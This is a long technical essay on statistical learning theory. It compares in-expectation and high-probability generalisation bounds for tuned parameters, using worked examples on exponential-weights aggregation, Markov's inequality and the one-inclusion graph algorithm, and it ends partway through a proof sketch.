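# In-expectation and in-probability generalisation bounds, and PAC-Bayes explanations of why aggressively tuned parameters generalise

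## What a guarantee for a tuned parameter says

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how much worse a prediction rule may do on new examples than on the past examples used to choose it. Its typical result is a generalisation bound, an inequality that limits this gap. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built the first general tools around 1970, and in 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced the notion of a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) answer.

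People commonly tune a model's single adjustable parameter by trying a range of values on the same examples and keeping the one with the lowest error. The chosen value often does better on new data than the available theorem would lead one to expect, sometimes at settings where the theorem gives no guarantee. Researchers disagree about why, and part of the disagreement is about what kind of guarantee anyone should want for such a value.

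A sample $S$ consists of $n$ examples $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ drawn independently from an unknown source $P$. A candidate $w$, such as a threshold, has a loss $\ell(w, z)$ on an example $z$. The loss lies between 0 and 1 unless another range is given; for a yes-or-no decision it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk $R(w)$ is the average loss of $w$ on new examples from $P$, and the empirical risk $r(w)$ is its average loss on the sample. The generalisation gap is $R(w) - r(w)$. The excess risk is $R(w) - \min_k R(k)$, which is how far the risk of $w$ is above that of the best single candidate on the list. If a spam filter makes mistakes on 2% of the sample and 3% of new mail, and the best available threshold would make mistakes on 2.5% of new mail, then the gap is one percentage point and the excess risk is half a point.

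### Why choosing on the sample matters

For a candidate that somebody fixed before seeing the sample, the theory is easy. The $n$ losses are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

$$\Pr\big(R(w) - r(w) > s\big) \le e^{-2ns^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $n = 10{,}000$ gives $s = \sqrt{\ln 20 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.012$. In at least 95% of samples, this one candidate's true risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most about 1.2 percentage points.

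The proof multiplies $n$ separate expectations together, which it can do only because the losses are independent. A tuned value $\hat w$ depends on the whole sample, so its loss on $Z_1$ also depends on the other examples. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains that an example from the sample and a fresh example are interchangeable for a fixed candidate but not for a tuned one, since swapping them might have led to a different choice. He compares tuning to a coach who lets each of many archers shoot once and sends the one with the best shot to the competition. The more poor archers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is chosen by luck.

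Choosing a rule by its fit to the sample can make its empirical risk useless as an estimate of its expected risk. In another of Seldin's examples, a learner tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even day. There are $2n$ students, the sample has size $n$, and the candidates are all $2^{2n}$ possible rules. Some rule fits the sample perfectly, so the empirical risk is 0. But at least half the students are not in the sample, and for them the rule does no better than chance, so the expected risk is at least 1/4. More data does not help if the number of students grows in proportion.

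Holding out a second set of examples fixes this, but only until someone uses that set to choose between methods. After that, the winner's score on it is biased too, even if the set is called a "test set".

### Aggressive settings

A worst-case guarantee holds for every data distribution, and so the hardest distribution determines its size. An aggressive setting is a parameter value outside the range in which the worst-case theorem gives a useful guarantee. Four kinds of parameter will serve as examples:

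- A temperature $T$ controls a mixture that weights each candidate in proportion to $\exp(-n\,r(w)/T)$. Lower temperatures put more weight on the best scorers. For squared loss with values in [0,1], Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, prove a guarantee for every $T \ge 4$, so smaller values are aggressive.
- A threshold is a cut-off on a score, such as the homework grade above which a school predicts that a student will pass. It is aggressive when the theorem cannot certify, at that cut-off, the error rate the user wants.
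- A prompt is the text that somebody puts in front of a language model's input. Searching all 20-token prompts over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with 100 scored examples gives a worst-case bound above 1, which is vacuous, since no error rate exceeds 100%.
- A step size is the distance an optimiser moves at each update. For convex objectives, London (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, covers shrinking steps that start at no more than $2/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ limits how fast the slope can change. Longer steps are aggressive.

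Whether a setting counts as aggressive depends on the theorem used to judge it. For squared loss, Høgsgaard and colleagues' general theorem needs a temperature of about 4.9, while their direct argument needs only 4. A temperature of 4.5 is therefore aggressive under the general theorem but not under the direct argument. There is also no reason to think that the hardest distribution resembles the one at hand. In *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, Sucker and Ochs (2022) tune the parameters of standard optimisers on data, and the tuned versions provably outperform related algorithms derived from worst-case analysis.

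### Two kinds of guarantee

Let $\hat w_S$ be the value that a tuning procedure picks from the sample $S$. An in-expectation guarantee is a number $\gamma(n)$ such that, for every source $P$ that the theorem covers,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R(\hat w_S) - r(\hat w_S)\big] \le \gamma(n).$$

An in-probability guarantee is a function $\varepsilon(n, \delta)$ such that, for every such $P$ and every failure probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

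$$\Pr_S\big(R(\hat w_S) - r(\hat w_S) \le \varepsilon(n, \delta)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The same two forms exist for the excess risk. In both, the source is fixed before the sample is drawn, so neither bound covers a sample chosen with the bound in mind. The user picks $\delta$. Van der Laan (2026) notes in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* that a smaller $\delta$ gives more certainty but a larger bound.

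Suppose that a thousand teams each draw their own sample from the same source and tune the same parameter. The in-expectation guarantee limits the average of their gaps, so a few teams may have very large gaps if the others' are small enough to compensate. An in-probability guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ limits the number of teams whose gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ to about fifty, but it doesn't limit how large those fifty gaps are. A team can't tell from either guarantee whether it is one of the unlucky ones. The 95% in the second guarantee describes the drawing of samples. Once a team has its sample, the inequality is either true or false for it, so the 95% is not the chance that the team's tuned value is good.

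The sample is one of three sources of randomness. The algorithm is another. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, visits the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters. London treats the algorithm as a fixed function of the data and a separate random draw, so that the data and the draw can be analysed separately. The third source is the test point, a new example drawn after training. The risk already averages over test points, so neither an in-expectation nor an in-probability bound on the risk guarantees the result on the next example.

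*Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) classifies bounds by whether they average over the sample and the algorithm's randomness. Some bounds average over both. The usual PAC-Bayes bound averages only over the algorithm's randomness and holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples. A "single-draw" bound averages over neither and holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the joint draws of sample and algorithm. This matches how most people work, training one network once on one dataset. However, each single-draw bound applies to only one way of choosing the predictor, while the usual PAC-Bayes bound covers all of them at once.

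### Drawing a predictor, or averaging over predictors

PAC-Bayes theory works with distributions over candidates. A prior is a distribution the user fixes before seeing the data, and a posterior is any distribution the user chooses afterwards. The mixture weights in the temperature example are a posterior known as the Gibbs posterior. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, distinguishes two ways to use a posterior. One can draw a single candidate from it at random, or average the predictions of all the candidates, weighted by the posterior.

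Averaging the candidates' predictions can give a lower risk than drawing one candidate at random. Suppose one candidate always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the true value is always 0.5. Under squared loss each candidate has risk 0.25, and so does a random draw between them. The equal-weight average predicts 0.5 and has risk 0, so its excess risk over the best single candidate is −0.25. A drawn candidate's excess risk is never negative, because it cannot beat the best candidate. For any convex loss, the averaged predictor's risk is at most the expected risk of a random draw, so an upper bound on the latter also holds for the former. An upper bound for the averaged predictor need not hold for the draw, and the possibility of negative excess risk causes trouble when converting one guarantee into the other.

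### Converting one guarantee into the other

When the loss has a maximum $M$, converting an in-probability guarantee to an average is easier than the reverse. The gap is at most $\varepsilon(n,\delta)$ on a fraction of at least $1 - \delta$ of the samples and at most $M$ on the rest, so the average gap is at most $\varepsilon(n, \delta) + \delta M$. London gives the conversion in this form. Without a maximum there is no general conversion. Mey (2020) points out in *A Note on High-Probability versus In-Expectation Guarantees of Generalization Bounds* that the excess risk could be 0 on nearly every sample and extremely large on the others.

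The weakness of this method is that it uses a single value of $\delta$. An in-probability guarantee usually holds for every $\delta$, which amounts to a limit on the whole tail of the distribution, and integrating that tail uses all of it:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] \le \int_0^\infty \Pr(X > s)\, ds.$$

Van der Laan's guide gives a simple example. If, up to constants, the excess risk is at most $\varepsilon_n + \ln(1/\delta)/n$ with probability $1 - \delta$, then the chance that it exceeds $\varepsilon_n$ by more than $\Delta$ is at most $e^{-n\Delta}$. Integrating this over $\Delta$ gives $1/n$, so the average excess risk is at most of order $\varepsilon_n + 1/n$, and almost nothing is lost in moving from the in-probability bound to the in-expectation one.

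The two methods can give quite different results. Mey considers an excess risk $X$ that stays below $1/(\delta n)$ with probability $1 - \delta$, for any $\delta$. When $X$ is at most 1, converting with the best single $\delta$ bounds its average by about $2/\sqrt{n}$, a much slower rate than the original $1/n$. Mey leaves open whether the slowdown is an artefact of the proof. For a bounded excess risk it mostly is, because the guarantee means that $\Pr(X > s)$ is at most $1/(ns)$, and integrating this from 0 to 1 (with the probability capped at 1) gives a bound of $(1 + \ln n)/n$. At $n = 10{,}000$ that is 0.001, against 0.02 by Mey's method.

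Markov's inequality is the standard tool for turning an in-expectation bound into an in-probability bound. If $X$ is never negative and its average is at most $\gamma$, then $X$ exceeds $\gamma/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. This holds because if more than a fraction $\delta$ of the samples had values above $\gamma/\delta$, those samples alone would push the average above $\gamma$. The resulting bound is larger than $\gamma$ by a factor of $1/\delta$, whereas a direct proof typically gives a factor of something like $\ln(1/\delta)$. At $\delta = 0.05$ these factors are 20 and about 3, and at $\delta = 0.001$ they are 1,000 and about 7.

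Markov's inequality needs the condition that $X$ is never negative. Suppose a mixture has an excess risk of −0.01 on ten samples out of eleven and +0.1 on the eleventh, so its average excess risk is 0. Applying the inequality anyway would put the excess risk at 0 or below on essentially every sample, but it is 0.1 on about 9% of them. van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, identify this cancellation as the reason some mixtures with excellent average guarantees can do badly with constant probability. Mey's conversion is safe because his predictor always belongs to the candidate list, so its excess risk cannot be negative. The generalisation gap, however, can be negative for any predictor.

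When Markov's inequality does apply, confidence boosting can reduce the $1/\delta$ factor it introduces. *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) describes the usual version, which splits the sample into $a + 1$ parts, runs the algorithm on $a$ of them and uses the last part to choose among the $a$ results. Each run exceeds $e$ times the average guarantee with probability at most $1/e$, so all of them do with probability at most $e^{-a}$, and the number of parts only needs to grow like $\ln(1/\delta)$. However, each run uses only a fraction of the data, and the final predictor is no longer the one that the user tuned.

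### A thousand settings and ten thousand examples

Suppose a user writes down $K = 1{,}000$ settings before seeing any data, scores all of them on the same $n = 10{,}000$ examples with a loss between 0 and 1, and keeps the one with the lowest empirical risk. The failure probability is $\delta = 0.05$.

Start with the average. Write $G_k$ for the gap of setting $k$. The exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality, with which Alquier's tutorial begins, gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda G_k}] \le e^{\lambda^2/8n}$ for each fixed $k$ and every $\lambda > 0$. The gap of the chosen setting is at most the largest of the $K$ gaps, and the exponential of the largest is at most the sum of the exponentials. Hence

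$$e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\max_k G_k]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max_k G_k}\big] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda G_k}\big] \le K e^{\lambda^2/8n}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_k G_k] \le \ln K/\lambda + \lambda/8n$. The best choice is $\lambda = \sqrt{8n \ln K} \approx 743$, which makes the two terms equal and yields

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{6.908}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.019.$$

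For the in-probability guarantee, each of the 1,000 settings gets an equal share of the allowance for failure, $\delta/K = 0.00005$. By Hoeffding's inequality the chance that setting $k$ has a gap above $s$ is at most $e^{-2ns^2}$, so the chance that any of them does is at most $K e^{-2ns^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20{,}000}{20{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{9.903}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.022.$$

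This holds for all 1,000 settings at once, so it holds for whichever one the user keeps. The figure for a single setting fixed in advance was 0.012. Choosing among 1,000 settings therefore adds one percentage point.

Adding $\delta M$ to the in-probability bound turns it into a bound on the average. At $\delta = 0.05$ this gives $0.022 + 0.05 = 0.072$, which is poor, but at $\delta = 0.001$ it gives $0.026 + 0.001 = 0.027$. Integrating the tail is better still. The tail bound $K e^{-2ns^2}$ is below 1 only when $s$ exceeds 0.0186, so the integral is at most 0.0186 plus a remainder of at most $1/(4n \times 0.0186) \approx 0.0013$, or 0.020 in total, which is within 10% of the direct result.

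Markov's inequality needs a quantity that is never negative, so one applies it to the positive part of the gap, which equals the gap when that is above zero and 0 otherwise. Its average obeys nearly the same bound. Add an imaginary setting whose gap is always 0, and the calculation above goes through with 1,001 in place of 1,000, which still gives 0.0186. Dividing by $\delta$,

$$\frac{0.0186}{0.05} \approx 0.37.$$

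With 95% confidence, then, the error rate on new data is at most 37 percentage points above the error rate on the sample. This bound is correct, but it isn't useful when the direct argument gives 2.2 points.

The two direct bounds, 0.019 and 0.022, are only slightly pessimistic in the least favourable natural case, where every setting is worthless and makes mistakes on half of all examples, independently of the other settings. Each empirical risk then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.005. By the normal approximation, the lowest of the 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations below 0.5, a gap of 0.016, and the gap exceeds 0.019 in 5% of samples. Real grids are seldom like this, because neighbouring thresholds give the same answer on almost every example. Their scores rise and fall together, which leaves much less chance variation to select on, but the formula still uses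 the full count of 1,000. This is one simple reason why a tuned parameter does better than its worst-case theorem guarantees.

The same calculation bounds the excess risk, for which the two guarantees differ more. The excess risk of the chosen setting is at most its own gap plus the amount by which the sample makes the best setting look worse than it is. The best setting does not depend on the sample, so the second term is zero on average, and the average excess risk is also at most 0.019. In a single sample, the second term may not be zero. Splitting the failure probability equally between the two errors gives a bound of $0.023 + 0.014 = 0.037$, nearly double the bound on the average.

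Mixing the settings instead of picking one widens the difference again. Høgsgaard and colleagues' theorem bounds the average excess risk of their mixture by $T \ln K/(n+1)$. For squared loss and $T = 4$, with the thousand settings and ten thousand examples, this bound is 0.0028, about a seventh of the bound for picking the best. No bound of that order holds with high probability for this mixture, because at every temperature there are distributions for which its excess risk is of a larger order with at least constant probability.

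### Four views

Some researchers conclude from results like this that only the in-probability guarantee answers a user's question, because the user has a single sample. They can cite Audibert's *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*, which studies a close relative of the mixture above. That rule's excess risk is of order $1/n$ on average, but for some distributions its deviations are of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. With ten thousand examples, ignoring constants, these are 0.0001 and 0.01.

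Others defend in-expectation bounds because they are often the only guarantees that cover the settings people use. A small average is also informative about a procedure that many people will run many times, even if it doesn't guarantee the result of any single run.

Supporters of PAC-Bayes bounds think counting candidates is the mistake. Their bounds replace $\ln K$ with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior, so the penalty is small when the posterior stays close to the prior, however many values the user could have tried. On this account, the good results at aggressive settings are to be expected.

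Critics of PAC-Bayes explanations accept the theorems but deny that they explain why aggressively tuned parameters generalise. A bound can be valid, and even numerically small, without identifying why a tuned value works, and the prior that makes the bound small may reflect the analyst's skill more than anything in the learning procedure.

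## The case for guarantees that hold with high probability

An in-expectation guarantee averages over many training samples, but anyone who tunes a parameter has only one. The summer-school lectures *An Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory and PAC-Bayesian Analysis* (Shawe-Taylor, 2021) start from this fact. For a fixed algorithm, class of predictors and sample size, each training set leads to a predictor with its own test error, so repeated draws of the training set give a distribution of errors. Shawe-Taylor notes that looking only at the mean of this distribution "can be misleading: learner only has one sample".

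Suppose method A has a 12% error rate on every sample, while method B has 6% on nine samples out of ten and 50% on the tenth. B is better on average, at 10.4%, but one sample in ten gives a predictor no better than a coin flip. Shawe-Taylor therefore focuses on the tail of the error distribution and compares the resulting guarantee to a statistical test. At the 99% level, a test's conclusion has less than a 1% chance of being false. Similarly, the failure probability δ is the chance that the training set misleads the learner.

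Audibert gives a practical reason to care about the tail. A bank must set money aside against possible losses, so two strategies with the same average loss can cost it very different amounts.

Using Markov's inequality to turn an average guarantee into an in-probability one loosens the bound by a factor of $1/\delta$. A better proof cannot always avoid this loss, because two theorems show, for different reasons, that a procedure can have an excellent average without an excellent tail.

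### Cancellation: the progressive mixture rule

The progressive mixture rule recomputes the temperature-weighted mixture after each example, then averages all $n+1$ mixtures, including the equal-weight mixture from before the first example. Its average excess risk is at most $T \ln K/(n+1)$, whereas Audibert shows that for any procedure that returns a single candidate from a list of $K$, some distribution makes the average excess risk at least of order $\sqrt{\ln K/n}$.

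Audibert's bad case needs only two candidates. One always predicts +1, the other always predicts −1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is +1 with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$ and −1 otherwise, where $\gamma$ is small, so +1 is the better candidate and its risk is lower by $4\gamma$. Let $p$ be the weight on +1 after the final averaging. The mixture then always predicts $2p-1$, and a line of algebra gives

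$$\text{excess risk} = 4\gamma(1-p) - 4p(1-p).$$

The first term is how much the weight on the worse candidate increases the loss, and the second is how much averaging two predictions that are wrong in opposite directions reduces it.

Take $n = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.02$. The excess risk is 0 if all the weight is on +1 and 0.08 if all of it is on −1. If the weight is evenly split, the excess risk is −0.96, because a constant prediction of 0 has risk 1 and the better candidate has risk 1.96. In the average, one even split therefore offsets twelve cases with all the weight on −1. If 120 of a thousand teams had all the weight on −1, ten had an even split, and the rest had an excess risk of 0, the average would be exactly 0. These team counts are invented, but the excess risks come from the construction. Markov's inequality cannot rule out such a pattern, because it applies only to nonnegative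 quantities.

The rule can favour the wrong candidate because its weights depend only on how far the +1 outcomes lead the −1 outcomes, and this lead is a random walk that drifts slightly upwards. At $T = 8$, the lowest temperature that Audibert's average bound covers for outcomes between −1 and 1, a lead of 20 for the −1 outcomes leaves the better candidate with a weight of about 1 in 22,000. If −1 gets ahead early and stays there, nearly all of the $n+1$ mixtures are wrong, so averaging them does not help. Audibert sets $\gamma$ at order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, which is small enough for such a run to remain possible and large enough for the resulting error to matter. In this example, with 10,000 examples, the average bound is 0.0006, while Audibert's 95% bound is about 0.1.

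Audibert's proof gives the bad run a probability of at least $n^{-c}$ for some constant $c$. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (Audibert, 2010) adds that $c$ is above 1/2, so failures this rare would be consistent with an average of order $1/n$ even without any cancellation. With 10,000 examples, the run in the proof begins with twenty −1 outcomes in a row, which has a chance of less than one in a million. This requirement is stricter than necessary, since the excess risk is positive whenever $p$ is below $\gamma$, but the theorem still establishes the size of the failures much better than their frequency. *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures* (Lecué and Mendelson, 2013) restates the theorem with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ grows, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports.

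Their own theorem shows that, for the mixture without the final averaging, at every temperature up to order $\sqrt{n}/\ln n$ there is a problem with two candidates on which the excess risk is at least of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ with probability above a fixed constant. Yet Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that the average excess risk is only of order $1/n$ at a constant temperature of 4 or more. Both results can hold only if large negative values of the excess risk offset the positive ones.

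Dai, Rigollet and Zhang (2012), in *Deviation Optimal Learning Using Greedy Q-Aggregation*, give explicit constants for a similar case, in which the inputs are fixed and the noise is normal with variance 1. With four candidates and a temperature of 4, the excess risk is at least $1/(4\sqrt{n})$ on at least 7% of samples. For a million examples, that lower bound is 0.00025, so these samples add at least 0.0000175 to the average. An earlier theorem of Dalalyan and Tsybakov shows that the average is at most $4 \ln 4/n$, or about 0.0000055. Samples on which the mixture beats its best candidate must therefore offset more than two thirds of that 0.0000175.

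### Rare failures: the one-inclusion graph algorithm

Cancellation is impossible in the second case, which is yes-or-no prediction without noise. An unknown rule from a known class labels every point correctly, so the best candidate has risk 0 and the excess risk is the error rate, which cannot be negative.

The VC dimension $d$ measures the richness of the class. It is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth designed the one-inclusion graph algorithm for this task. The algorithm lists every labelling of the $n$ sample points and the test point that some rule in the class produces. An edge joins any two labellings that differ at exactly one point, and the designer gives each edge a direction before seeing any data. When the sample does not determine the label of the test point, two labellings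 remain, joined by an edge, and the algorithm predicts the test point's label from the one that the edge points to.

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that one can always direct the edges so that at most $d$ arrows leave any labelling. If we draw $n+1$ points and hold out each in turn as the test point, the algorithm makes a mistake on a held-out point only if the arrow for that point leaves the true labelling, so at most $d$ of the $n+1$ turns end in a mistake. Because the points are interchangeable, the average error is at most $d/(n+1)$. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) shows that this bound is optimal to within a factor that tends to 1.

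For a single sample, Markov's inequality turns this average guarantee into a bound of $d/((n+1)\delta)$. The best that any algorithm can achieve is of order $d/n + \ln(1/\delta)/n$, which is far smaller when $\delta$ is small. In 2004 Warmuth conjectured that the one-inclusion graph algorithm always achieves this rate. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) refuted the conjecture for most classes of practical interest, including intervals on a line and half-spaces in two or more dimensions. For these classes, and for a wide range of $\delta$, some way of directing the edges keeps the average guarantee up to a constant but, with probability at least $\delta$, has an error of at least order $d/(n\delta)$, which matches the bound from Markov's inequality up to constants.

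The simplest class shows how. Each rule labels at most one point 1 and all others 0, so $d = 1$. The source is uniform over $2n$ points, the true rule labels all of them 0, and for simplicity the sample consists of $n$ different points. In every set of $n+1$ points, only one arrow may leave the all-zero labelling, so the designer can choose one point that the algorithm will get wrong when the others form the sample. If the designer chooses these points at random, all but a fraction $1/n$ of the samples have an error of order $\ln n/n$ or less. To make large errors more likely, the designer must concentrate the mistakes on a few samples, no two of which may lie in the same set of $n+1$ points.

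Aden-Ali and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code that Varshamov and Tenengolts introduced in 1965. They number the points from 1 to $2n$ and call a sample bad if the sum of its numbers, divided by $2n+1$, leaves whichever remainder is most common among the samples. Two bad samples never differ in just one point, because swapping one number for another changes the sum by less than $2n+1$ and so changes the remainder.

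The whole construction can be checked by hand when $n = 2$. There are four points and six possible samples, and two of the samples, {1,4} and {2,3}, add up to 5. Adding a third point to {1,4} gives {1,2,4} or {1,3,4}, and adding one to {2,3} gives {1,2,3} or {2,3,4}. These four sets are all different, so the designer can place all four mistakes on these two samples. On each of them the algorithm gets both unseen points wrong, for an error rate of 1/2. It makes no mistakes on the other four samples, so the average error is 1/6, which is within the guarantee of 1/3.

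With $n = 10{,}000$, at least one sample in 20,001 is bad. If exactly one in 20,001 is bad, the average error is 0.000025, a quarter of what the guarantee allows, but a team that draws a bad sample still has an error rate of 50%.

A user who sets $\delta = 0.05$ could reasonably ignore a failure on one sample in 20,001. The full proof uses several remainders at once, which makes the failures more frequent and less severe. For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.001$, its constants give an error of at least 0.006 on at least one sample in a thousand, with an average error of at most 0.0002. The optimal rate at that $\delta$, leaving out its constant, is 0.0008.

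These versions of the algorithm are deliberately bad, and for some classes a different way of directing the edges achieves the optimal high-probability bound. But the good and bad versions have the same average guarantee up to a constant, so a user who knows only that guarantee cannot tell which version they have.

### How the two failures differ

When failures are rare and the excess risk is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the excess risk can reach twenty times its average on at most 5% of samples. When positive and negative values cancel, the average sets no such limit, because large enough gains on some samples can offset losses on the others, however frequent those losses are.

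The failures also differ in how easily a user can detect them. In the one-inclusion example, the learner fails badly on very few samples, and a hundred fresh labelled points would reveal its 50% error rate. In the example of Dai and colleagues, with 10,000 examples, at least 7% of samples have an excess risk of 0.0025 or more, which noise would hide in the same check. Confidence boosting helps against rare failures but, as Aden-Ali and colleagues point out, the argument for it fails when the excess risk can be negative.

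### What caution costs

On this view, how much stricter a user must be to get a high-probability guarantee instead of an average one depends on whether a direct high-probability proof exists for the procedure. When one does, the difference is small. In the earlier case of a thousand settings scored on ten thousand examples, suppose a user wants an error rate of at most 5% on new data. Under the average guarantee, the user can accept a setting with up to 3.1% errors on the sample. The limit falls to 2.8% for a 95% guarantee and 2.4% for a 99.9% guarantee.

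No temperature $T$ gives the mixture an optimal high-probability guarantee. Raising $T$ makes the mixture less likely to put all its weight on the wrong candidate, but it also leaves more weight on poor ones. Lecué and Mendelson showed this for lower temperatures, and advised that exponential schemes "simply should not be used" in this setting. For higher temperatures, Høgsgaard and colleagues describe a problem where the outcome is always 0, one candidate predicts 0, and many others all predict the same slightly larger number. Once $T$ is above order $\sqrt{n}/\ln n$, these others take at least half of the weight if there are enough of them, and the excess risk is then at least $1/(4\sqrt{n})$ on every sample.

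A cautious user then has to change the procedure. They could use a repair such as Q-aggregation, but the simplest alternative is to pick the candidate with the lowest empirical risk. With the earlier thousand settings, the resulting bound is thirteen times larger than the average bound, but it covers most individual samples.

On many problems that sacrifice brings no benefit. Lecué and Mendelson also prove that the mixture achieves the optimal order with high probability, even at low temperatures, under a condition on how the candidates' losses vary. The condition holds, for instance, when the best possible prediction rule is among the candidates. In the bad cases above, some candidates have nearly the same risk but make very different predictions. A user can look for such ties in the sample, but the same sample also determines which of the tied candidates looks better.

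## The case for guarantees that hold on average

Textbooks usually treat average guarantees as second best. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) calls them the weaker kind, and the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) suggest pairing them with a high-probability bound. Defenders of average guarantees accept that they are weaker, but argue that they hold in more cases, including more aggressive parameter settings and worse-behaved data, and that they describe what a procedure does on most samples.

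Average guarantees are also easier to prove. Alquier gives the basic PAC-Bayes bound in both forms, and the average form has no $\ln(1/\delta)$ term. For 100 candidates, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this only lowers the bound on the generalisation gap from 0.020 to 0.015. The stronger argument comes from a procedure where the two guarantees differ much more.

### Mixing at a constant temperature

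The procedure is aggregation with exponential weights, the temperature-weighted mixture from the earlier sections. Its predictor $\hat f_T$ averages the predictions of $K$ candidates $f_1, \dots, f_K$, with weights proportional to $e^{-n\,r(f_k)/T}$, where $n\,r(f_k)$ is the total loss of candidate $k$ on the sample. A candidate whose total loss is $T$ higher than the best candidate's gets $1/e$ of that candidate's weight. At $T = 4$, a candidate whose total loss is 20 higher gets less than a hundredth of the best candidate's weight.

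The usual PAC-Bayes bound recommends a temperature that grows with the sample. For one candidate drawn at random with these weights, Alquier's average bound puts the excess risk at no more than

$$\frac{1}{8T} + \frac{T \ln K}{n}.$$

The first term shrinks as the temperature rises, while the second grows. The bound is smallest at $T = \sqrt{n/(8 \ln K)}$, which for 100 candidates is about 16 with 10,000 examples and 165 with a million. At $T = 4$ the first term is 0.031 however much data there is, so by this bound a constant temperature is an aggressive setting.

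The choice matters in practice. With a million examples, suppose one candidate's empirical risk is 0.0001 above the leader's. That candidate keeps 55% of the leader's weight at $T = 165$ but almost none at $T = 4$.

For a convex loss the same bound holds for the mixture, but it ignores the gain from averaging.

### The question that Lecué and Mendelson left open

Lecué and Mendelson proved that the mixture can perform poorly even on average when the temperature is very low. Below some constant temperature, whose value they did not compute, its average excess risk on some problem with two candidates is at least of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the best possible order is $1/n$.

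In a 2010 draft of the paper, Lecué and Mendelson called this result surprising. The progressive mixture achieves the best order on average at a constant temperature, even though it averages in mixtures built from only part of the data, which ought to make it less efficient. Dalalyan and Tsybakov had also proved an average bound of the best order for exponential weights when the inputs are fixed in advance. Either random inputs made the problem truly different, or the mixture's behaviour changed sharply at some constant temperature. Lecué and Mendelson thought the second explanation more likely, but in the published version they wrote only that the matter "remains to be seen".

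Their example shows how such a change can happen. The outcome is always 0. The input is $+1$ with probability $1/2 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $-1$ otherwise. Candidate A predicts 1 when the input is $+1$ and 0 when it is $-1$, and candidate B does the opposite. A is wrong on the rarer input, so its risk is lower by $2/\sqrt{n}$. If the mixture gives A the weight $\theta$, then

$$\text{excess risk} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}(1-\theta) - \theta(1-\theta).$$

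As in Audibert's example, the first term is the harm from putting weight on the worse candidate, and the second is the gain from averaging. The weight depends on A's lead, which is the number of $-1$ inputs in the sample minus the number of $+1$ inputs. The gain is large only when the lead differs from zero by at most a few multiples of $T$. If $n$ is odd, the lead is never zero, so at a very low temperature one candidate always has nearly all the weight and the gain disappears. The harm remains, because B is ahead on about 2.3% of samples.

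When the temperature $T$ is about 1 or more, and much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, a normal approximation gives an average excess risk of about $(0.046 - 0.054\,T)/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples, the average is about $-0.0017$ at $T = 4$ and rises to about $+0.0005$ as $T$ approaches 0. The sign changes at roughly $T = 0.84$. If the difference between the candidates is larger, but still of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the sign changes at a temperature closer to 1, but not above it.

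### The 2026 theorem

In July 2026 Høgsgaard and colleagues proved that the mixture is optimal on average at any large enough constant temperature. For squared loss on [0,1], every $T \ge 4$, every list of $K$ candidates and every distribution of the data,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat f_T)\big] \le \min_k R(f_k) + \frac{T \ln K}{n+1}.$$

With 100 candidates, 10,000 examples and $T = 4$, the last term is $4 \times 4.605 / 10{,}001 \approx 0.0018$. The average bound for picking the candidate with the lowest empirical risk is 0.015, and reducing it to 0.0018 would take about 680,000 examples.

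The user needs to know only the range of the outcomes to choose the temperature. If the outcomes lie between 0 and $b$, the temperature must be at least $4b^2$. Dalalyan and Tsybakov's theorem for fixed inputs instead requires a temperature of at least four times the noise variance, which users seldom know. Lecué and Mendelson had given this kind of dependence on unknown quantities as a reason to consider the method risky.

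### How the proof works

The proof begins by drawing one extra example, which makes $n+1$ in all. Hold out example $i$, build the mixture $\hat f^{(-i)}$ from the other $n$, and record its loss on example $i$. The examples are interchangeable, so each of these $n+1$ losses has the same average as the loss of the real mixture on a new example:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat f_T)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\big(\hat f^{(-i)}(X_i) - Y_i\big)^2\right].$$

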